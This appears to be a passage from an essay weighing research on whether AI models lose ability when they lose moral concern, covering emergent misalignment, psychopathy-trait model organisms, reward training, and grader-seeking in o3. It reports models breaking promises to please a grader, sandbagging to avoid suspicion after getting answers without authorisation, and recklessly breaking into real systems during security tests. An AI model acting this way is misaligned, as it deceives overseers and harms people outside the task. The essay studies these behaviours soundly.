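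Some of the lost points may not reflect lost ability, because a model that has learned to give wrong answers will fail tests it could otherwise pass. Domingues and colleagues gave this reason for leaving one result out of their average, a 22.6-point drop in mathematics scores after training on wrong answers to mathematics questions. They did include a 10.6-point drop in science scores after training on wrong legal advice.

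*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effects of malice from those of incorrect training data. Su and colleagues trained some models on answers written in the voice of an evil character, and others on advice that was merely incorrect. The evil training made conduct much worse but hardly changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The incorrect advice produced almost no malice but lowered scores across subject areas. Railton's claim predicts that the evil training would lower scores more. The study compared these models with the originals rather than with copies trained on neutral answers, which might have improved a little. It may therefore slightly understate the loss from the evil training, but the measured loss was very small.

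Other results are more mixed. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), training a model against its own beliefs made it misaligned. Its MMLU score stayed within about a point of the original, but it scored five to eight points lower at following instructions than a copy trained on true statements. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) compared training on insecure and secure code in four models. They found no detectable loss on MMLU, but an AI judge rated the coherence of the models' answers to open questions about 12 points out of 100 lower on average after insecure code than after secure code. One of the four models was rated more coherent after insecure code. Training that makes a model misaligned may well cause a modest loss of ability that knowledge tests don't detect.

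Knowledge tests also missed most of what was wrong with Elliot, who went bankrupt despite a normal IQ. MMLU consists of short questions with fixed answers, so a model could keep its score while becoming very bad at running a business for a year. None of these studies gave a badly trained model a long project to manage, so they are much stronger evidence against a general loss of intelligence than against a loss of good judgement.

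### Why a little bad advice changes so much

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o's internal activity to find out why narrow training had such broad effects. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into features that each tend to be active for a particular kind of content. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after bad training. The one with the strongest effect on behavior is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in an ordinary copy of GPT-4o, the model answered in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their behavior.

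Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from human writing, and training it on bad advice makes it more likely to answer as some of the nastier ones. Suppose a model can answer as a helpful expert or as a villain, and starts with a 99 per cent chance of being the expert. The villain gives bad car advice nine times in ten, and the expert once in a hundred. By Bayes' rule, one piece of bad car advice raises the probability of the villain from 1 per cent to about 48 per cent, and a second raises it to about 99 per cent. The villain would also recommend robbing banks, so training on bad car advice makes that answer more likely too. Training doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but it similarly favours whatever makes the examples more probable.

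Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features in four other models back to a million web documents. The best matches included recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made it give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time.

Not everyone accepts that the model switches to a bad character. According to Costa and Vicente, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that a question's distance from the training examples predicts how likely the model is to answer it harmfully. Telling an ordinary model to play an evil character produced a different pattern. But Domingues and colleagues found that the eight kinds of misconduct they measured mostly rose and fell together, with a single factor accounting for 77.5 per cent of the variation.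 Something like a character would be expected to produce that result, though deception was partly independent of the rest. Both findings could be true if a bad character comes out more strongly on subjects close to the training examples.

Costa and Vicente think bad training also damages a model's ability to play characters in general. They had models answer a questionnaire about morals as 100 different people. Before any extra training, GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme answers 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Insecure code also made its answers erratic. When it answered the same question ten times as the same person, its highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart on a scale from 0 to 5 in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two cases after secure code.

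This is the best support for Railton in these experiments, since a model that portrayed everyone as an extremist would be a poor guide to what people want. But training on secure code caused much of the same damage, and nobody checked the answers against those of real tour guides. The portrayals became cruder and less stable, but this does not quite show that the model understood people less well.

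If the villain explanation is roughly right, ability survives because fiction is full of clever villains, so a model can switch from playing a kind expert to playing a nasty one without losing what the expert knows. The explanation also makes emergent misalignment an imperfect test of Railton's claim, which is about the absence of moral concern, because the model would be imitating malice. A psychopath hurts people when he gains by it or doesn't mind, but a model that tells a user to electrocute himself gains nothing.

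### Models with psychopathic traits

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on the most psychopathic answers to a personality questionnaire. The models' average psychopathy score on a different questionnaire rose from 2.16 to 3.58 out of 5. They approved of harm 50 per cent of the time, up from 22 per cent, in dilemmas where it would be wrong on any ordinary moral view. Given three chances to lie for gain, they lied about 1.5 times on average, up from once. Their ratings of their own ability to read other people's feelings hardly changed (3.84, against 3.62 before training).

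In the other study, *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) strengthened three features associated with Dark Triad traits in one model, Llama-3.3-70B. Its callousness score rose from 1.77 to 3.73 out of 5, and it became more likely to take credit for a team's work or report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage, but not more likely to lie. Its rating of its own ability to read feelings fell from 3.92 to 3.50, and weakening the same features raised this rating to 4.42.

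Railton could point out that the model lost a little understanding along with its concern. But weakening the features raised the model's rating of its own understanding and also slightly raised its callousness score, to 2.10. When Berg and Lulla told the model to play a Machiavellian, its callousness score reached the maximum, yet it rated its ability to read feelings at 4.27, higher than before. All of these scores are the model's ratings of itself, and such ratings are weak evidence of insight, as they are in people.

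Neither study tested general ability. Lulla and colleagues gave human volunteers two tests of risk-taking and a game of strategy, the kinds of task in which psychopaths sometimes do badly. They did not give these to the models, partly because the tasks depend on feedback from one move to the next. Berg and Lulla found that strengthening five features instead of three made the model fail to answer most items on one test properly. The loss of moral concern could have caused this, but strengthening five unrelated features might have done the same, and they did not report trying that.

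### Knowing the right answer and acting on it

Correlations between ability and moral scores across ordinary models seem to give mixed support for weak convergence. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared general capability with results on several ethics tests. Among chat models, capability correlated at 0.39 with scores on questions about duty and at 0.51 with scores on questions about justice. But more capable models showed less restraint about seeking power in text-based games (a correlation of −0.46), although scores on that measure varied little between models.

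These models are now old, but the same contrast appears in the scores that Domingues and colleagues recorded before any bad training. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave false answers to 23 per cent of factual questions, compared with 32 and 46 per cent for two smaller and older Gemma models. It was also far less likely to flatter users by agreeing with their mistakes. But when a scenario gave it a reason to deny a fact, it denied the fact 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for the older models. The newer model may be better at playing the part a scenario assigns to it, in which case greater ability made it more obedient and less honest in these scenarios.

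Ethics tests mostly measure what a model knows. A more capable model should do better on questions about justice for the same reason it does better on questions about chemistry. Myers and Everett attribute much of models' agreement with human moral intuitions to safety training. Bad training can also leave the right opinions in place. When Costa and Vicente gave the morals questionnaire to models trained on insecure code, without assigning them a persona, most still rated care and fairness highly. They also rated nearly everything else highly, so this may show a habit of agreeing more than a conviction. Still, a model can evidently endorse kindness on a questionnaire and recommend violence in its next answer, much as Dung's professor gives good advice that he doesn't follow.

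Railton asks only that a system respond reliably to what matters ethically, so a stable disposition to treat people well would count as moral concern, even in a system without feelings. If moral concern did require feelings, and language models have none, then these experiments removed no moral concern and are not evidence for or against Railton's claim.

It is harder to show that the models acted on moral concern reliably. Berg and Lulla found that some features changed how the model described itself but not what it chose to do in their scenarios, so its self-descriptions are poor evidence of how it will act. The choices were also only answers about imaginary situations, with nothing at stake. Training on 6,000 pieces of flawed code was enough to overturn the disposition, so it was not very robust. It seems that these models had a real tendency to behave decently, which the training weakened,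 but that the tendency fell well short of what people expect from someone with firm principles.

### Concern during the original training

Removing moral concern from a trained model does not test whether the model needed it while learning. The model might keep abilities that moral concern helped it acquire. The difference between Elliot and the patients injured as infants suggests that the timing of an injury can matter a great deal, at least in humans.

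Bad training may not remove much. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on fewer than 200 examples of secure code, which almost completely stopped the malicious answers. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. Good conduct could hardly return so quickly if the model had lost what it originally learned about how to behave. We would not expect a model that has lost little to show much damage elsewhere, so the small drop in test scores is weaker evidence against Railton than it first appears.

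Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each, varying only the material about AI. The first model got ordinary web text, and the second got the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus extra writing about AI systems, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one model's extra writing the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers then asked each model to choose, as an AI assistant, between a good and a bad action.

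| Original training text | Bad choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Extra examples of AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Extra examples of AI behaving well | 9% |

The extra good examples also cut bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent on questions that the researchers had not used as a basis for any of the extra writing. The extra bad examples made no difference on those questions. The benefit of the good examples lasted through later training in how to be a helpful assistant.

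Adding examples of good behaviour lowered the models' average scores on seven ability tests by up to 4 points, whereas Railton might expect the best-behaved model to be the most able, or at least no less able. The loss was small and may have come from the repetitive, machine-written text rather than the good behaviour, but there is no sign that better conduct made the models more able.

The experiment still doesn't test what a mind would be like if it had learned without moral concern. All four models were trained on the same sort of novels, letters and advice columns, in which people mostly care what happens to each other. Only the material about AI differed. Removing everything in which one person's welfare matters to another would remove most of what a model could learn about people. If the model then understood people badly, nobody could tell whether the cause was a lack of concern or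 a lack of information. A better experiment might rewrite the text so that every narrator reports the same facts but is indifferent to suffering, though this would be expensive.

Even that experiment would involve a system that learns by predicting text, whereas Railton has in mind agents that learn by dealing with others. A language model has nobody to trust or help during its original training, yet it learns a great deal, so learning evidently does not always require caring about anyone. Railton could reply that the model depends on people who did care, since they wrote honestly enough for their words to be worth learning from. The model would then be another case of exploiting an epistemic community without being able to build one.

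## What imitation and reward training select for

A language model has nobody to trust or help during its original training, but developers then train it further by having it act and scoring what it does. Byrnes thinks training on scores pushes a system towards ruthlessness and imitating people holds it back. If so, how ruthless a model becomes depends heavily on how much of each kind of training it gets.

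### Prediction and reward

In the first stage, called pre-training, the model predicts each next word in a vast amount of text. After every prediction, a program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more probable. Only accuracy counts, whether the text is a nurse's letters or a swindler's, so this stage favours the ability to tell from the context who is writing and to continue in the same way, rather than kindness or cruelty as such.

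In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times. A grader, usually another program, scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the model's code. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely, regardless of why they scored well.

Developers used to do far more pre-training than reward training. In January 2025, reward training for DeepSeek R1 took about 5 per cent as many hours of chip time as its pre-training. For Beam, a model from October 2026, reward training took at least 1.7 times as many hours as pre-training, according to Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*. He also quotes estimates that between early 2024 and late 2026, pre-training fell from 67 to 7 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing, while reward training and other later stages rose from 5 to 55 per cent.

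A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* told Byrnes that this shift should make him less certain that models get their abilities mostly from imitation. It probably should, but chip time is a poor measure of how much each kind of training influences a model, because much of the time in reward training is spent generating attempts, and thousands of attempts at one problem may teach the model only a little.

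### Evolution and childhood

Reward training resembles natural selection in that it keeps what works without regard to why it works. Biologists describe how selection changes a population with the Price equation, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and score ÷ average score.

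The covariance is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to score higher than attempts that don't.

Suppose a model cuts corners in 20 of every 100 attempts at a task. Cutting corners succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and careful work 40 per cent. If training keeps only the successes, it keeps 12 attempts that cut corners and 32 careful ones, so the share of corner-cutting rises from 20 to 27 per cent. After ten rounds it would be about 94 per cent. But if the grader caught more than a third of the successful corner-cutting and gave it no credit, the share would fall.

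A trait can also spread when nobody is scoring it. *Trait Hitchhiking* describes a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The score depended only on the action's quality, but the actions also had a second trait correlated with quality. That trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Callousness could spread this way if callous attempts happened to succeed more often, and so could patience or honesty.

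The analogy between reward training and evolution fails in two relevant ways. First, a model can get a high score by convincing the grader that bad work is good, whereas an animal can't fake its number of descendants. Reward training therefore favours deception wherever the grader is easy to fool. Second, reward training starts with a model already trained on an enormous amount of text about how people behave, whereas natural selection had no record of human behaviour to start from.

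The starting point can make a large difference. The research group Geodesic uses a toy model to show "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the habits a model brings to reward training affect which habits that training strengthens. In the example above, a model that began by cutting corners once in 1,000 attempts would cut them in only about 5 per cent of attempts after ten rounds. With more rounds, it would eventually cut corners as often as the other model, so a good starting point only delays the effect of a bad grader.

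Childhood is the more hopeful comparison. A child hears how people talk about right and wrong, and adults then praise or scold her for what she does. A language model goes through similar stages in roughly the same order. But Byrnes estimates that a model reads tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of text before it does anything, whereas a child acts from the start. A child's parents also see her in many situations over many years, while a grader typically sees one attempt at one task.

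The largest difference between how children learn and reward training is that most children find a playmate's crying unpleasant even when no adult is watching. In reward training, a person's distress affects what the model learns only if a developer has included it in the score. In that respect, a model that learns only from such training resembles a callous child, who responds to other people's distress only when it comes with a penalty.

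### Pleasing the grader

Reward training might teach a model to do its tasks well, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what models believed about the grader.

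Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during one run of reward training, before any safety training, and further trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For example, one copy was trained on documents in which the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones, and another on documents with these preferences reversed. Neither style is better, so a model that cared about its users should have followed their preference in both cases.

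The later versions favoured the grader more, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leaders or an imaginary European law. When the conflict was between two of the other authorities, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run, so they had not simply become more responsive to any sort of authority.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to complete its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke its promise.

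| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task done, leaders want honesty | Grader wants honesty, leaders want the task done | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time. The documents changed its behaviour most when they led it to believe that honesty would score well. It then kept its word more often than the early version did, much like the patient amoral agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is honest for as long as honesty benefits it. Someone who tested it only under a grader that rewarded honesty would have thought its character had improved.

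Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's test is whether an agent keeps to its principles when circumstances change. The late version clearly fails it, at least on this task and on a second one, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify records. It sometimes acknowledged the conflict between the grader and the company's leaders in its written reasoning, then broke the promise anyway.

There are several reasons for caution. The models had not had the safety training that a public model gets. The increase was clear on some coding tasks but small or uncertain on others. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but a model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. They also treat grader-following as something a model does in certain settings, not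 as a fixed trait, so a model that does it in one setting may not do it in others.

The effect may not occur in every model, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it is evidence against the idea that any amount of reward training produces a model that follows the grader.

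Training that rewards cheating seems to have a stronger effect. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

### Why varied tasks might make it worse

Developers now train models on a huge range of tasks, and Lambert puts the number of training environments at about a million. One concern is that this variety encourages models to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reward training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

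*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a model gets 10,000 attempts. If they are all at one game, it can practise that game's tricks 10,000 times and has no need to think about the grader. If they are spread over 1,000 games, it gets only ten attempts at each, but it can practise working out what the grader rewards on every attempt, and what it learns in one game may help in the next. With enough variety, this general habit could become dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

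That result depends on assumptions that may be false. In the toy model, thinking about the grader must give the model some advantage from the start, and the skill must carry over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. One reader doubted that thinking about the grader would be worthwhile, since it adds work for a model that has to learn each game anyway.

A more basic difficulty is that trying to work out what the user really needs carries over between tasks just as seeking reward does. A model that always did this would score as well as a reward-seeker wherever the grader was accurate, and would lose only where the grader made mistakes that a reward-seeker could exploit. Varied training may therefore favour general motives over narrow habits without favouring bad motives. Whether the model learns to serve the user or to pursue a high score depends on the quality of the graders.

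A model can also be dangerous without thinking about its score. A reader of *Physics of RL* imagined a powerful agent whose reward depends on its owner's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The agent might threaten to kill its owner unless he exercises, purely to raise those numbers. It would be as amoral as an agent that seized control of its own scoring system. Conversely, the reward-seeker in the toy model might behave well after training if it kept considering what a good judge would approve of.

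### Teaching character

Developers can also reward good conduct directly. Researchers rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, in realistic situations from fields like health and education. On most of more than 50 separate tests, these models did better than a comparison model that had used the same amount of computing. The worry is that such training may give a model a collection of habits that fit the training examples rather than a general concern for people.

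Anthropic's experiments give some support to both answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. Although the models were trained to give advice rather than to act, this cut their own misconduct to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the "constitution" in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved scores on that test but made no difference in separate audits.

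Learning to give good advice also changed what these models did, so they were less like Dung's professor than one might have expected. The villain explanation of emergent misalignment would account for this, because training on wise and humane advice should make a model more likely to answer and act as a decent person.

But such success seems to be less common than developers would like. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' own result with near-copies of the test is an example. Both findings can be true if a model learns general lessons from examples that include the reasons for good conduct, and narrow ones from examples that only show which answer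 to give.

People can be inconsistent too, as when a man is scrupulous with his customers but cheats on his taxes. But the callous traits of psychopathy tend to appear at work, at home and in prison, and clinicians find them hard to change. A model's decency and misconduct both seem to depend more on the setting, and a modest amount of training can change either. This makes a model easier to improve, but it also makes it harder to infer from good behaviour in one setting how the model will behave in another.

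### Recklessness in the security tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but the tests were misconfigured and connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

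The models stuck to their plan for too long. This looks more like the narrow attention that may have kept psychopaths playing too long in the card game than the impulsiveness of Hare's petrol-station robber, who dropped one plan for another on a whim. A forced pause helped the psychopaths, and a pause in which the model had to list the evidence that a target was real might help the model too.

It is harder to say whether the models were amoral, because they had a reason to think that nobody could get hurt. An actor who fires a gun he was told is a prop is not callous. But if he notices that the gun is unusually heavy and fires it anyway, people will blame him for not checking, and they may fairly take this as a sign of how little he cares. The models were roughly in the position of the actor who notices the weight, since they had evidence that someone could get hurt and gave it too little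 weight.

Researchers could separate carelessness from indifference with two further tests. In the first, they would tell the model plainly that the target was real. If the model then stopped, it cared about the difference, at least in the sense of acting on it. In the second, the model could finish its task only by recognising that its surroundings were real. If it noticed the clues when they helped but missed them when they got in the way, the problem would be its goals rather than its attention.

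Training could produce this sort of recklessness without anyone intending it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that people judging an agent's actions reward it for completing a task in some situations and for holding back in others. In a sandbox (a closed-off practice environment), an automatic scorer often checks only whether the agent completed the task, so completing it earns a reward every time.

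Suppose that in 10 of every 100 situations the right thing to do is to stop. Human judges would give a score of 100 to an agent that always stops in those situations and 90 to one that never does. The automatic scorer would give them 90 and 100. If four-fifths of the training takes place in the sandbox, which uses the automatic scorer, the agent that never stops will average 98 and the one that always stops when it should will average 92. Selection continues after training, since customers give more work to agents that finish their jobs, while platforms cut off agents that break the rules.

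Other cases look more like calculated cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This took foresight and attention to what an overseer would think, as one would expect of a successful psychopath. The model could also have been playing the part of a cheat, which human writing describes in great detail, but the difference hardly matters to anyone relying on its work.

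### New mathematics and the limits of imitation

Byrnes is pessimistic because he thinks imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. Early in 2026 he told Liron Shapira that language models had shortcomings that would never go away. He thought they struggled more the further they got from anything people had explored or written about.

By the autumn, AI systems were proving things that no human had been able to prove. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had long relied on, about how quickly a computer can tell whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero and how quickly it can find the shortest routes between all the points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.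 The improvement in speed is tiny, but many other results had depended on the assumption that no such improvement was possible. In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization, the study of how to find the best choice under constraints.

If finding proofs that experts had failed to find counts as going "far beyond what people know", Byrnes was wrong about what systems built from language models would do. But his own sealed-box test was harder, and finding proofs in established fields does not meet it.

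How much the proofs show about imitation depends on how much of the models' ability to write them came from imitation rather than reward training. OpenAI and Anthropic both train models on human text and then with rewards, and according to estimates that Lambert quotes, most of their computing now goes to the later stages. Mathematics suits reward training unusually well because a program can check a formal proof, so much of the ability may well have come from rewards. If it did, Byrnes could keep his view of imitation, but he would have to give up the idea that reward training adds only a little to what a model can do.

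Researchers disagree about how much reward training adds to what a model learned by imitation. Byrnes cites three papers from 2025 that play down its contribution. On this view, it mostly makes a model more likely to do what it could already do occasionally. But others have found problems that a small model never solved before reward training, however many attempts it made, and solved every time afterwards. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied the question in an artificial system of rewriting rules, where they knew exactly what the pre-training data contained. Their title, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, indicates that they side with those who think reward can combine simple skills into new strategies.

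A company could test this on its own mathematical systems by having the version from before reward training try the same problem a very large number of times. If that version would find the proof once in a million attempts, reward training has made an existing ability more reliable. If it would need 10<sup>50</sup> attempts, reward training has created an ability that imitation could not have supplied in practice.

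Byrnes has said that a result like the second might confuse him, provided that the models had not also become ruthless. The o3 experiment and the case of the hidden answers show that reward-trained models can act dishonestly to get a better score. But Olmo showed no such shift, and Kutasov and colleagues could still improve their models' conduct with stories and good advice. A thoroughly ruthless agent might fake that improvement, but it would have had no reason to start only after reading the stories unless it had learned from them what its overseers wanted to see.
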